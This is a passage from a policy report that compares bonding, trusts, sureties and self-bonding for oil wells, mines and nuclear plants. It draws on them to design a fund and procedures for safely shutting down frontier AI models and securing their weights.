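The switch to P50 has little effect on the combined figures because most of the sites would no longer need supplemental security. The bureau estimates that industry would save about $484 million a year over 20 years, nearly all of it in bond premiums.

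Counting earlier owners is the most important change, and the case for it is quite strong. If Chevron must pay when a small successor fails, a bond from the successor protects Chevron rather than the taxpayer. BOEM makes this point itself. IPAA adds that the majors were already paid for the risk through higher sale prices, and that the 2024 rule would have made some independents post security twice for the same site, once to the seller and once to the government. According to Offshore's *US Interior Department announces ‘rollback’ of supplemental financial assurance rule* (2026), about $6 billion of the $6.9 billion would have fallen on small businesses.

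Still, a solvent former owner gives the current owner no reason to finish the cleanup, and the site stays open while the government finds a former owner and persuades it to act. Environmental groups quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior proposes rollback of Biden-era offshore financial assurance rule* (2026) say the proposal shifts cleanup costs to taxpayers. GAO had recommended higher supplemental bonds as recently as February 2024.

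The case for the lower credit threshold rests on default rates. On average, 0.21 percent of companies rated BBB− default within a year, against 0.87 percent of those rated BB−. BOEM calculates that excusing the companies between the two thresholds adds about $1.6 million a year in default risk and saves $13.7 million in premiums. It plans to check ratings at least once a year and demand security from companies that fall below the threshold. That is reasonable as long as a company can still get a bond just after losing its rating, when sureties are least willing to write one. The bureau found only two BB-rated oil and gas companies that went bankrupt within a year of losing that rating, and both reorganised without abandoning their closure duties.

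The case for P50 is weaker. BOEM reports that many companies said it was closest to their own internal estimates, but that is hardly an independent check. IPAA argues that overestimates and underestimates balance out, so P50 covers the total liability across all properties. That holds only if costs are spread evenly around the median, and closure costs may well not be. Suppose that of ten similar platforms, five cost $10 million each to remove, three cost $15 million each, and two storm-damaged ones cost $40 million each. The total bill is $175 million. Ten P50 bonds of $10 million would raise $100 million, and ten P70 bonds of $15 million would raise $150 million. Even if the errors balance, a surplus on one company's bond can't pay for a shortfall on another's.

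Neither rule came with a full account of its effects. IPAA complains that the government listed the measurable benefit of the 2024 rule as "N/A". The 2026 proposal gives a detailed estimate of what companies would save but no overall figure for the extra risk to the public. BOEM says it will try to estimate that risk for the final rule. The comment period closed on May 15, 2026, according to BOEM's *Financial Assurance Requirements for the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*, and the bureau appears not to have issued a final rule by early December.

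A percentile is a good way to express how much protection a wind-down fund should give, because the regulator has to state how often it is prepared to be wrong. But a percentile would be hard to calculate for AI. The offshore estimates rest on years of reported costs from shallow water, and IPAA says they don't work well in deep water, where companies have closed few sites. It wants the government to use each deepwater operator's own audited estimate instead. Frontier AI has even less of a record than deepwater drilling, so a regulator would have to start from the developer's own figures and have somebody independent test them, because the developer saves money by estimating low.

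### Idle wells that never close

A well that produces nothing costs money to plug and very little to leave alone. Operators therefore have an incentive to call it idle and say they might need it again, as they could in Texas before the 2001 reform.

Federal law now defines an idled well as one that has not operated for at least four years and has no expected future use, so an operator can keep a well out of the category by claiming it has a future use. Under BLM's policy, an operator must post a bond for its full liability once more than half of its wells are idled. A company with 100 wells in one state, 45 of them idled, would fall below that threshold. Closing the idled wells alone would cost about $3.2 million, but under the June proposal the company could hold a $25,000 bond until a review led to a higher one.

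Offshore regulators watch for unused equipment, which they call "idle iron," and can order a company to remove it. The industry's removal record in the Gulf is fairly good. According to IPAA, by the end of 2025 companies had removed more than 80 percent of the roughly 7,100 platforms ever installed there and closed nearly 90 percent of the wells. The letter argues that heavy bonding would slow this work by diverting money from it.

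BOEM has proposed a partial answer to that objection. A company that will finish closing a site within a year could avoid posting new security by showing the bureau a signed contract or a detailed schedule, plus proof that it has set the money aside. If it missed the deadline, it would have to post the full amount within ten days of being told to. An AI regulator could treat a system's planned retirement the same way and spare a solvent developer the cost of a bond for the system's last few months. The ten-day rule is the weak part, because a company that misses the deadline may well have run out of money.

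Hosted AI models mostly have the opposite problem. Keeping an old model available ties up servers, so developers are tempted to shut it down too quickly. Users who depend on the model would often welcome a short delay.

A developer could announce that it had retired a model but leave a copy of the weights, former customers' conversations and working access keys in place for years. This would cost almost nothing but carry a real risk of theft. The regulator should therefore keep the last portion of the fund until the developer has shown what happened to the files and keys.

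### Demands that regulators put off

The government bureaus that oversee offshore drilling have been trying to fix their bonding rules since 2014. Oil prices collapsed during the first attempt. BOEM issued tougher guidance in September 2016 and withdrew it in February 2020. It proposed a new rule later that year, then replaced that proposal with another in 2023. Industry groups and several states sued over the final version in June 2024, before it took effect. In April 2025 a court paused the case so that the new administration could reconsider the rule. As of March 2026, BOEM had not demanded any of the supplemental security the 2024 rule called for.

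The official reason for the latest retreat is that the rule burdens energy companies in a market with "high volatility and depressed prices". Two months later, the industry wrote in its letter that the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz was a reminder of how badly the country needed its own oil. Low prices and a threat to supply were both used as reasons not to ask companies for money.

Regulators have a reason to hold back in a downturn. A demand for cash can push a struggling company into the bankruptcy that the bond is supposed to cover, and then the regulator gets neither the money nor the cleanup. BOEM argues similarly that companies with more capital to invest are less likely to fail. But the demand seems unnecessary in good years, when companies look strong, and cruel in bad ones, so a regulator who is free to choose the timing may never find a good time to make it.

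The regulator's other duties make this harder. BOEM's stated aim is to protect taxpayers without harming offshore investment, and these two goals conflict whenever it issues a demand. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the government split offshore leasing and safety enforcement between separate bureaus, then merged them again in July 2026. Democrats and environmentalists complained that the merger undid a key reform (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

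An AI regulator would come under similar pressure. Developers would say in a slump that a deposit would put them out of business, and in a boom that they needed the money to stay ahead of China. An agency whose job included promoting the national AI industry would find both arguments hard to resist. BOEM deals with about 185 companies, but an AI regulator would have only a handful, so demanding a deposit from one of them could threaten a large part of the industry.

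Waiting to collect the money is even riskier for AI than for oil. When oil prices recover, an unprofitable well can become worth owning again, and a buyer may take on the duty to plug it, but a two-year-old AI model will not regain its value when investors become more optimistic. Collecting the full sum before launch avoids most of this problem because the regulator never has to decide when to demand it. The regulator would still need fixed rules for later increases, because a developer may grow quickly and then weaken quickly.

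### Mines: reserves counted as security, and water that never runs clean

Alberta lets oil sands companies use oil still in the ground as a kind of security. Under its Mine Financial Security Program, which began in 2011 and also covers coal mines, a company posts only a base amount as long as its reserves and other mine assets are worth at least three times its cleanup liability and the mine has more than 15 years of reserves left. After that, it must build up the deposit in stages so that the full sum is in place before the mine runs out.

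Alberta's auditor general reported in July 2015 that the province held C$1.57 billion in security at the end of 2014, less than 8 percent of the mines' estimated liability of C$20.8 billion. The auditor warned that the formula for setting that security could overstate what the mines were worth, partly because it gave probable reserves the same weight as proven ones. Since then the estimated liability has more than doubled, and the security has not kept pace.

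The programme resembles self-bonding, in which some US coal companies rely on their own financial strength. It rests on the idea that someone will always be willing to own a mine with plenty of valuable oil and take on its cleanup. That may be true while oil is expensive. If the price falls for good, the security shrinks as the operators weaken, and the province has to ask for billions of dollars from companies that can no longer raise the money. Canada's 2019 Redwater judgment put cleanup duties ahead of lenders in a bankruptcy, but that only helps if the bankrupt company has assets left to sell. The US offshore rule uses the same three-to-one ratio, though it counts only proved reserves.

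A frontier developer would probably want to offer its valuation or expected revenue in place of a deposit. This would be a worse arrangement than Alberta's, because oil stays in the ground when a company fails, and someone else can sell it later. An AI model loses its value much faster, and the customers who made it valuable start to leave as soon as they hear the developer is in trouble.

The Summitville gold mine in Colorado shows how far a bond can fall short of cleanup costs even without an optimistic formula. The operator opened the mine in 1986, sprayed cyanide solution over heaps of crushed ore to dissolve the gold, and went bankrupt in December 1992. The site was leaking acidic, metal-laden water into a tributary of the Alamosa River, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency had to take over water treatment immediately to prevent a larger spill. Colorado held a bond of about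 $5 million, but the cleanup eventually cost the public more than $150 million, some thirty times as much. The state took on the running costs in 2021 and is still treating the water.

The regulators had estimated the cost of an orderly closure, in which the operator would regrade and replant the land before leaving. They had not accounted for an operator that disappeared in winter with the heaps still full of cyanide, or for acid that would keep forming for decades. A wind-down fund could fail in the same way if a developer based its estimate on an uneventful retirement with six months' notice and a full staff. The estimate should assume that the staff have left and something has already gone wrong.

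Shutting down an AI server stops it from doing further harm, whereas rock that a gold mine has exposed to air and rain keeps producing acid after the mine closes. Most of the cost of closing a hosted model should therefore fall within months. The exceptions are stolen weights and faulty or malicious code that has already spread to other people's computers. These can cause trouble long after the developer has gone, and money can only partly put it right.

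## Ways to hold the money, and what each is worth in a failure

A bond of the right size can still leave the regulator short if the money behind it depends on the company that has just failed. Forms of financial assurance that are cheaper for the operator tend to be worth less when it fails. Regulators held about $10.2 billion in financial assurance for US coal mines in 2017, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018). Surety companies guaranteed 76 percent of it. Another 12 percent was collateral, such as cash, bank guarantees and claims on land. The remaining 12 percent was self-bonds, backed only by the mining companies' own promises.

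### Cash in trust

To set up a trust, a developer hands money to a trustee, usually a bank, which may spend it only on the purposes named in the trust agreement. If the trust is properly separate from the developer, the developer's creditors can't claim the money in a bankruptcy, and the trustee can start paying for servers and engineers the same day.

The drawback is the cost of tying up cash. In the earlier example of a $300 million closure, if the trust earns 4 percent a year and the developer's investors expect 12 percent, the deposit costs them the difference, $24 million a year.

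The best-known trusts of this kind pay for closing US nuclear power plants. Since 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required owners to secure the money for decommissioning, which means taking a reactor safely out of service and reducing the radioactivity until the site can be released. An owner can deposit the whole sum before the reactor starts or build it up while the reactor operates. NRC rules require a prepaid deposit to be held in an account separate from the owner's assets and outside the administrative control of the owner and its affiliates. In 2022 the NRC objected to a clause that appeared to let Holtec, the owner of the closed Indian Point plant in New York, appoint itself as an investment manager of the plant's trust, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2022).

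Federal energy rules also limit how utilities' decommissioning trusts use their money (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations). A trust may spend it only on decommissioning and its own running costs, and its manager may not buy the utility's securities except through index or mutual funds. The draft guidelines called for a trustee independent of the utility and worth at least $100 million (Federal Register, 1995).

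Owners report on their trusts every two years while a reactor is running, and every year once it is within five years of closing or has closed. They must correct any shortfall by the time the next report is due. NRC's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (2026) puts the trusts for 94 operating reactors at about $84 billion at the end of 2024, and those for 23 reactors in decommissioning at $11.5 billion. The staff checked the operating reactors' trusts against the commission's minimum formula or a cost estimate for the site and found no shortfalls. All 23 closed reactors had either enough money or additional guarantees.

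That is a much better record than the one for wells and mines, but much of it is due to rising share prices. Callan, an investment consultancy that counts a slightly different set of reactors, found that trusts covered almost 100 percent of estimated costs in 2024, up from 82.5 percent in 2022. Most of the improvement came from a 58 percent rise in the S&P 500 share index over the two years, and utilities paid in only $163 million in 2024. The typical trust at an investor-owned utility held 64 percent of its money in shares, so it would lose about 19 percent of its value if share prices fell by 30 percent and its other investments held steady. That loss would undo most of the recent gain.

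A utility may have decades to make up an investment loss from a market crash. But an AI developer could fail in the same month as the crash, and an index fund full of technology companies would lose value at the same time. A wind-down trust should therefore hold short-term government debt, even though it earns less.

Money held in separate custody still needs supervision. A 2025 assessment by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Decommissioning Trust Fund Oversight*, recommended closer monitoring of how owners use the money, and more financial expertise and written procedures for the staff who check it.

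### Letters of credit

The Wyoming Department of Environmental Quality's *Financial Assurance* (2023) defines a letter of credit as a bank's guarantee to pay a named beneficiary. For a wind-down fund, the beneficiary would be the regulator. If the developer failed, the regulator would present the documents the letter requires, and the bank would pay from its own money. The bank would then try to recover the sum from the developer.

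With a letter of credit, the developer keeps the use of its cash until the regulator draws on it, but it pays the bank a fee and usually gives up part of its borrowing capacity. The main weakness is that letters expire, and a bank may decline to renew one just as the developer's finances start to weaken. The regulator therefore needs the right to draw the full amount if the developer has no replacement by a set date.

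### Surety bonds, and many claims on one surety

A surety bond also lets a developer keep most of its cash. Coal companies typically paid sureties 1 to 2 percent of the cleanup cost each year, according to estimates in Insurance Journal's *Alpha Natural Facing Big Insurance Buy for Abandoned Mines Shortfall* (2015). At that rate, a $300 million bond would cost an AI developer $3 million to $6 million a year. A surety would probably charge more at first because it has no record of AI closures, and it might ask for collateral too.

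Sureties prefer defined jobs that end on a known date. State mining regulators told GAO that surety bonds suit short-term obligations better than water treatment that may go on indefinitely. Most of the work in an AI closure is defined and short-term, but the model weights would need guarding for years, and a small trust would suit that job better.

A surety bond is worth nothing if the surety can't pay. West Virginia requires sureties to be on an approved federal list or to hold a state insurance licence, and forbids them to cancel a bond during its term (*W. Va. Code R. § 38-2-11*). Such checks don't always work. After one surety failed, Alabama had collected only $127,000 of $760,000 by May 2017. Alaska had collected none of a $150,000 bond from another failed surety.

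Those sums are small, but West Virginia came close to a much larger loss in 2020, when ERP Environmental Fund, a company that owned dozens of defunct coal mines and no productive ones, ran out of cash. The state could call on $115 million in surety bonds, nearly all from one company, Indemnity National. Insurance Journal's *The Tiny Insurance Company Standing Between Taxpayers and a Costly Coal Industry* (2022) describes how Indemnity expanded after 2017, when bigger insurers were leaving coal. By 2021 it had written 67 percent of West Virginia's coal bonds, worth $620 million, and its customers included many companies that had already been through bankruptcy.

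In March 2020 the state's top mining regulator, Harold Ward, told a judge that an ERP bankruptcy could end up "potentially bankrupting the Defendant's principal surety". The judge put ERP into receivership instead, which allowed time to sell its assets. David Wiley, who runs Indemnity's parent company, says the surety would have survived because it had reserves, collateral from mine owners and reinsurance (insurance that an insurer buys for itself). He may be right, but the ERP bonds came to nearly seven times Indemnity's 2021 profit.

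Receivership avoided a collapse but didn't get the mines cleaned up quickly. More than two years later, ERP still held 73 of its original 120 permits, and Indemnity's bonds covered 69 of them. Wiley said it had cut its exposure by 43 percent, much of that by transferring mines and their bonds to other companies. The state depended so heavily on one surety that it was afraid to collect on the bonds.

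An AI regulator would have the same problem if two or three sureties specialised in frontier developers. It could limit how much of the total any one surety may guarantee, and favour sureties that earn most of their money from other business. It should also keep some cash on hand, since a surety may take weeks to examine a claim and the company that owns the servers may not wait.

### Promises from the developer or its parent

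Nobody holds any money under a self-bond, so if the operator fails, the regulator has to claim against it in bankruptcy court alongside other creditors. Self-bonding costs an operator almost nothing, and federal coal rules make it easy to qualify. A company needs a history of solvency and either a credit rating of A or better, a net worth of at least $10 million, or at least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States. Its self-bonds cannot exceed 25 percent of its tangible net worth, but a state might not know how much the company has promised to others.

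Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the largest US coal companies, went bankrupt between August 2015 and April 2016. They accounted for about $2.4 billion of the $3.86 billion in self-bonds nationwide in May 2016, according to federal figures quoted by Sierra Club (2016). A federal advisory three months later put their total at about $2 billion.

| Company | Self-bonds | Security that states obtained during the bankruptcy |
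|---|---|---|
| Peabody | $1.2bn | about 15% of the total |
| Arch | $485m | $75m, or 15% |
| Alpha | $676m, of which $411m in Wyoming | $61m for Wyoming, or 15% of its share |

The Peabody figures come from Insurance Journal's *Peabody Reaches Coal Mine Cleanup Deal with 3 U.S. States* (2016) and the Arch figures from Taxpayers for Common Sense. Alpha gave Wyoming a priority claim over other creditors, payable only if the company was liquidated. In each case, the state was promised full payment but ended up with security for about 15% of the amount.

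The financial tests gave almost no warning. Wyoming approved Arch for self-bonding again in September 2015, four months before it filed for bankruptcy (American Geosciences Institute, 2016). Peabody began applying to renew its self-bonds 13 days before it filed, and it still qualified. *Investigative Report of Coal Self-Bonding in Wyoming* (Interior Department Office of Inspector General, 2018) found that Peabody had not submitted false information. The guarantor was a subsidiary that owned the mining assets, and Wyoming law required officials to use its audited year-end accounts and ignore more recent ones. A subsidiary's accounts can look healthy while its parent is running out of money, and the parent's creditors may then draw on the subsidiary's assets.

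States also found it hard to act once they knew. Wyoming ruled in 2015 that Alpha no longer qualified and ordered it to replace its $411 million self-bond. Alpha went bankrupt without doing so, and the state let it keep mining with no valid security because coal sales were the most likely source of cleanup money. Barba (2016) reported in *Peabody Reaches Deal With Regulators On Outstanding Reclamation Obligations* that Peabody told the court it couldn't keep its mines open if it had to secure the full amount.

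The companies eventually provided proper security. Alpha replaced its Wyoming self-bond about 17 months after the order. Peabody arranged $1.26 billion in surety bonds and $14.5 million through a state bond pool, according to World Coal's *Peabody Energy announces plans for US reclamation assurances*. They could do this because their mines kept producing coal throughout the bankruptcy. A failed AI developer would be losing customers every week and might have nothing left to offer a surety by the time it reached a settlement.

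In August 2016 the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement urged states to accept no new self-bonds until the coal market stabilised, which it did not expect before 2021 (OSMRE 2016). The government withdrew the advisory in October 2017, according to the Western Organization of Resource Councils' *Now is the time to end self bonding*. In 2018 GAO asked Congress to consider abolishing self-bonding for coal mining, the only energy or mining activity it had reviewed that still allowed the practice. The Bureau of Land Management had ended it for metal and other hardrock mines in 2001.

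Wyoming was among the states that acted on their own. In 2019 it approved rules that limit self-bonds to 75 percent of an operator's obligation and rely on credit ratings, which a state official told Wyoming Public Media would give a more current picture of a company's finances. But Wyoming did not send the changes for federal approval until May 2024, according to OSMRE's *Wyoming Regulatory Program* (2024). Self-insurance for miners' disability benefits has since come under dispute too. *Advocates Urge Labor Department to Reject Rollback of Black Lung Self Insurance* (Carter, 2026) describes a campaign against new guidelines that opponents fear will let coal companies shift the cost of these benefits onto a federal fund.

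A parent guarantee costs little and lets the regulator pursue the parent company if the developer fails. Its value depends on the parent's other business. Alphabet, with its advertising income, would be a strong guarantor, whereas a holding company that owned only an AI developer would add nothing.

The NRC's test for a nuclear company that guarantees its own decommissioning costs is stricter than the test for coal. The company needs a credit rating of A or better, well above the BBB− in the 2024 offshore rule. It also needs either US assets worth at least ten times the sum it guarantees or at least 90 percent of its assets in the United States. An AI rule could apply the ten-times test to the parent and drop the 90 percent alternative, which doesn't measure whether the parent has enough assets.

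### Funds shared by the industry

Some US states let coal operators post a bond for less than the full cost of cleanup and pay into a common pool that makes up the difference. An operator posts a set amount per acre and usually pays a fee on each ton of coal it mines. If it fails, the state uses the operator's bond first and then the pool.

West Virginia has relied heavily on this arrangement. Bonds there have historically covered 10 percent of actual reclamation costs and the shared funds the other 90 percent, according to West Virginia University (2024). The funds come from taxes on coal mining, so they take in less as the industry shrinks, which is also when more mines fail. DeSmog's *Exposed* (2020) reported that during the ERP crisis, state officials told the court the company's collapse could overwhelm the main fund. The state later set up a mutual insurance company for mines. Virginia's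 pool is also fragile. Three forfeitures among the costliest self-bonded mines would bankrupt it, according to state estimates in Virginia Conservation Network's *Reclaiming Coal Mines* (2024).

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes shared guarantee funds for AI, modeled partly on deposit insurance, which repays savers when a bank fails. The funds would compensate people harmed by AI when a lawsuit would probably fail because nobody could have foreseen the harm, or would be too slow or expensive. The money would go to victims rather than to closing systems, but a shared wind-down fund would face many of the same design choices.

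Under the proposal, membership would be compulsory, because the riskiest companies would be the keenest to join a voluntary scheme. Companies would pay in advance, since a levy after a failure takes money from the survivors when they may be in trouble themselves. Only the AI industry would pay, not taxpayers or users. West Virginia's fund also collects from operators in advance, but it taxes each ton of coal mined, and the amount a company mines is a poor guide to how likely it is to abandon its mines.

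A flat levy makes careful developers pay for careless ones. Suppose five developers each have a system that would cost $300 million to close. Four are careful and have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, while the fifth has a 10 percent chance. The expected cost is $3 million a year for each careful developer and $30 million for the careless one, or $42 million in all. A flat levy would charge each developer $8.4 million a year. Each careful developer would pay nearly three times what its own risk justifies, and the careless one would pay less than a third.

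A risk-based levy would charge $3 million and $30 million instead. Erdélyi and Erdélyi prefer this approach because it is fairer and gives companies a reason to behave well, though they admit it is complicated to run. Some coal pools already vary the amount an operator posts per acre according to its compliance record. For AI, nobody can yet calculate a developer's chance of failure with much confidence, so the levy would have to rely on things an inspector can check, such as the developer's debts, its cash reserves and whether it has tested its wind-down plan. Setting the levy from early signs of trouble would be safer than raising it sharply once a developer is already weak.

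One slump could bring down several frontier developers at once, because they are few and depend on many of the same investors, chip makers and cloud companies. For a wind-down fund, that makes it hard to accept Erdélyi and Erdélyi's view that a crisis large enough to drain their schemes is very unlikely. Even without a slump, the fund in the example would need about seven years of levies to pay for one closure. Maryland has a better arrangement for coal, in which operators post the full estimated cost and a pool pays only when that is too little. A shared AI fund could work the same way, as a backup for unexpectedly expensive closures.

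### Security that falls with the developer

A developer may want to pledge assets it already has instead of finding new money. The regulator should then ask what those assets would fetch in the week the developer fails, which may be far less than they are worth at launch.

**Shares.** The developer's own shares are the worst choice because they lose most of their value when the developer fails, which is when the fund is needed. Character.ai's winning bid was about 3 percent of its earlier valuation. If a developer's shares fell that far, a $300 million pledge would yield less than $10 million, and the developer would need to pledge more than $9 billion in shares to cover the closure. The ban on nuclear trusts buying their own utility's securities guards against the same problem.

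**Computing credits.** Prepaid credits are useful because server time is one of the main things a closure needs. But the contract may end when the developer goes bankrupt, or may forbid anyone else to use the credits. They should count only if the cloud company has agreed directly with the regulator to honour them after a failure. Even then, they can't pay engineers, and a small cloud company that gets most of its income from the developer might fail at the same time.

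**AI chips.** Chips can be resold, but their price depends on demand for AI. If several developers were selling in a slump, the regulator might get well under half of the original value. At a 60 percent loss, covering $300 million would take $750 million of chips. Lenders may also already have a claim on them. Wyoming's revised coal rules no longer accept personal property, the legal category that includes movable equipment, as collateral. Chips could still be valuable to whoever has to keep the service running for a few more weeks, so a right to use them may be worth more than a right to sell them.

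**Guarantees from investors.** A guarantee from a large investor with many other sources of income could be very good security. A guarantee would be weak if it came from a fund that mostly owns AI companies, or from a chip maker or cloud company whose biggest customers include the developer. The regulator could subtract a guarantor's AI holdings and income from AI developers before deciding whether the guarantor is strong enough.

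A mixture of cash and surety bonds would probably work best. For a $300 million closure, which the table also assumes, a developer could keep $60 million in trust to pay for the first few weeks and cover the other $240 million with bonds from several sureties. At the 8 percent cost of cash assumed earlier and a 2 percent surety premium, this would cost $9.6 million a year, compared with $24 million for an all-cash fund.

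| Form | Who holds the money | Who can draw on it | Yearly cost to the developer | On the day the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in trust | An independent trustee | The trustee, for closure work the regulator approves | About $24m | Available at once, beyond the reach of creditors |
| Letter of credit | A bank, until it has to pay | The regulator | A bank fee and less room to borrow | The bank pays quickly, provided the letter hasn't expired |
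| Surety bond | A surety, until it has to pay | The regulator, unless the surety does the work | $3m to $6m at coal rates, perhaps with collateral | Good if the surety is sound, but payment may be slow |
| Parent guarantee | Nobody sets money aside | The regulator, through a claim on the parent | Very little | Good only if the parent has strong income from elsewhere |
| Self-bond | Nobody sets money aside | The regulator, as one creditor among many | Almost nothing | Possibly worthless; coal states secured about 15% |
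| Shared fund | A public agency | The regulator, after using the developer's own security | $3m to $30m, depending on risk | Good if the fund has had time to grow and few members fail together |

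## Shutting down an AI system safely

An inspector can decide whether to return a coal mine's reclamation bond by inspecting the slopes and plants on the site. Shutting down an AI system leaves much less to inspect, so a wind-down plan has to state in advance what will count as proof of each step and who will certify it. The certifier shouldn't work for the developer, because the developer gets money back when the steps are certified.

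| Step in closing a hosted model | Evidence that it is done | Who could certify it |
|---|---|---|
| List every copy and every dependent service | An inventory that matches cloud bills, contracts and access records | An independent security auditor |
| Stop new sign-ups | Test purchases fail in every channel | The regulator, posing as a new customer |
| End agents' tasks and cancel their credentials | No tasks are running and old keys no longer work | The auditor, and customers for the keys they issued |
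| Close access | Requests to the model return errors | The regulator, and each cloud partner for its own service |
| Return or delete user data | Export records, deletion logs and certificates of destruction | A data-protection auditor and the storage companies |
| Keep what investigators need | A sealed, indexed archive | An outside custodian |
| Settle what happens to the weights | A destruction record, a storage contract or a receipt | The auditor and any new custodian |

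The developer has to suspend routine deletion of logs on the first day of the shutdown, even though the archive is complete only near the end. Otherwise, during a two-month shutdown, routine deletion could erase the record of what caused the shutdown.

### Closing the service

To shut down a model completely, a developer needs to know where all its copies are. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends keeping an inventory of AI systems with links to the software, incident plans and the names of the people responsible. For a frontier model, the inventory should also include backups, fine-tuned versions, test copies and anything cloud partners hold. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI and personal data, adds the data feeds that supply a model and the products that use its output. It warns that a retired fraud detector could keep sending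 people false alarms because nobody switched off one interface.

An auditor can look for model copies missing from the developer's list by checking the cloud bills, since storing even a forgotten copy of a large model costs money. The developer should file the list with the regulator and keep it current, because the people who could reconstruct it may leave before it is needed.

Microsoft retires OpenAI models on its Azure cloud in two stages. It first bars new customers while letting existing ones continue, and later returns an error to everyone. The first stage is worth copying because it prevents more customers from adopting a model they will soon have to replace, though a dangerous model may need to be shut down too quickly for it.

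Shutting down agents takes more care. The developer should stop them from accepting new tasks, let short tasks finish, and bring long ones to a point where a person can take over, with a record of what each agent has already changed. The developer can then cancel the agents' credentials, the keys and passwords that let them into other systems. If an agent is causing harm, the developer has to cancel its credentials first and accept that some work will be left half-finished.

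The developer cannot revoke every credential. A customer may have given an agent access to its email, code or bank account, and only the customer can withdraw that access. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government bodies to shut down each agent's processes and to deal separately with its memory, tools and logs. According to NHIMG, a publisher that covers machine credentials, decommissioning most often fails in shared clouds and agent systems, where shared credentials, inherited permissions and automation keep "mostly retired" systems working. A list of cancelled keys is therefore weak evidence that a system has been shut down. The auditor should try a sample of the old keys, and check a few weeks later that no scheduled job has restarted an agent.

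Closing access is the easiest step to verify. Anthropic says requests to retired Claude models fail, and anyone with an account can test that. But a model called "retired" may still be available to some users. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. OpenAI similarly kept GPT-4o running for developers. The certificate should therefore require that requests fail in every channel.

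The developer has to return user data to its owners before deleting the rest. Deleting a file may leave copies in backups, so the textbook chapter recommends methods such as cryptographic erasure, which destroys the key to encrypted data so that nobody can read it. It also advises the developer to check for legal holds before deleting anything, and to record what was deleted, when, and on whose authority.

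Those deletions can conflict with an investigation. NIST warns against "irregular or indiscriminate" deletion because a retired system may come up in later security or legal inquiries. A customer's private conversations can be the only evidence of what an agent did. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the conversations connected to a known incident or legal claim, seal them with an outside custodian, and set a date for deleting them.

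NIST's list of things worth preserving includes the model's predictions and even usernames and passwords, if someone would need them to run or understand the old system. The archive should hold only the passwords that open the archived system itself, not live keys to other systems such as a customer's database.

### What existing standards require

None of the four main standards requires anyone to set money aside for closing an AI system.

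Australia's shutdown guidance is the most detailed. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) tells agencies to define what they are closing, assess the effects, warn the people affected and help them find alternatives. They must then wipe or repurpose the servers, end cloud services so that no data remains, keep compliance records and deliver a final report. The standard covers both vendor and in-house systems, according to GovTech Review's *DTA releases new AI technical standard*. But an agency that uses a hosted model can wipe only its own computers, not the developer's.

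ETSI (2025), the European telecoms standards body, devotes one of the 13 principles in its AI security standard to disposal. A developer that decommissions a model must involve whoever controls the data and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". The principle's title mentions models, but it is unclear whether this provision also requires deleting the weights. Other provisions are more useful for a shutdown, especially the requirements for an inventory of assets and their connections, and for logs that support investigations.

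ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, has little on shutting systems down safely. Its list of controls (ISO/IEC, 2023) includes a deployment plan but no retirement plan, and mentions decommissioning only once, in an item about documenting staff and their skills. Organisations need not adopt every control on the list. The standard does require event logs while a system is in use, and its guidance covers policies for disposing of data.

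In Govern 1.7 of its voluntary framework, NIST asks for procedures to phase out AI systems safely, without increasing risk or making the organisation less trustworthy. In its guidance, NIST suggests that these procedures cover dependent systems, the move to a replacement, and where and for how long to store old models. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the framework for developers of the largest models and adds material on protecting weights.

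Two of the standards touch on funding. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to provide the resources that its AI management system needs, and NIST includes financial risks among the subjects of a decommissioning policy. A solvent company could satisfy either with a line in next year's budget, which would be worthless in a bankruptcy. NIST's guidance, as reprinted by myctrl.tools, also recommends removing a system when the organisation lacks the capacity to fix its problems. A developer that can't fix a system may also be unable to remove it safely. A wind-down law could take most of its checklist from these standards, but it would have to add a funding requirement.

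### Deleting, guarding or transferring the weights

The hardest decision is what to do with the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of its released models and of models in significant internal use, which it describes as a "small and low-cost first step". The company repeated the promise in the constitution it wrote for Claude, according to The Decoder. Other developers' intentions can be harder to establish. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked the company to publish a clear policy on what happens to weights after a model is retired.

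Storing a model is cheap because it is only a file. A model with 2 trillion learned numbers, at two bytes each, would take up 4 terabytes. At $25 per terabyte a month, storing three copies would cost $3,600 a year. Keeping the model in service is far more expensive because specialised chips must be kept available to run it. Anthropic reports that the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to the number of models served, and the blogger thezvi agrees in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this cost is real.

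Guarding the file can cost far more than storing it. If it takes eight security staff at $300,000 each per year, guarding costs $2.4 million a year, or $24 million over a decade, compared with $36,000 for storage. A working developer spends little extra because the same staff already protect its current models. Once the developer has failed, the archive has to pay the full cost. Anthropic's promise can therefore be expensive for anyone else to take over, even if it costs Anthropic little.

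The risk of theft also accumulates, so a 1 percent chance each year comes to nearly 10 percent over ten years, and nobody can reverse a theft. A custodian could reduce the risk by keeping the file encrypted and offline and splitting the key among three organisations, so that any two could open the file. But somebody would have to vet the keyholders, replace ageing disks and check that the file still opens.

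The strictest protection may not have to last for decades, because a thief gains little from stealing a model when equally capable ones are free to download. A regulator could review each archive once a year and relax its security once such models are available, though it should wait longer if the archived model is unusually skilled at something dangerous.

Deleting the weights costs the least but is hard to prove. If the developer has always kept the weights encrypted, destroying the keys makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. An unencrypted copy that an employee or a thief made earlier would still be usable. An auditor can certify that the copies on the inventory were destroyed, but not that no others exist.

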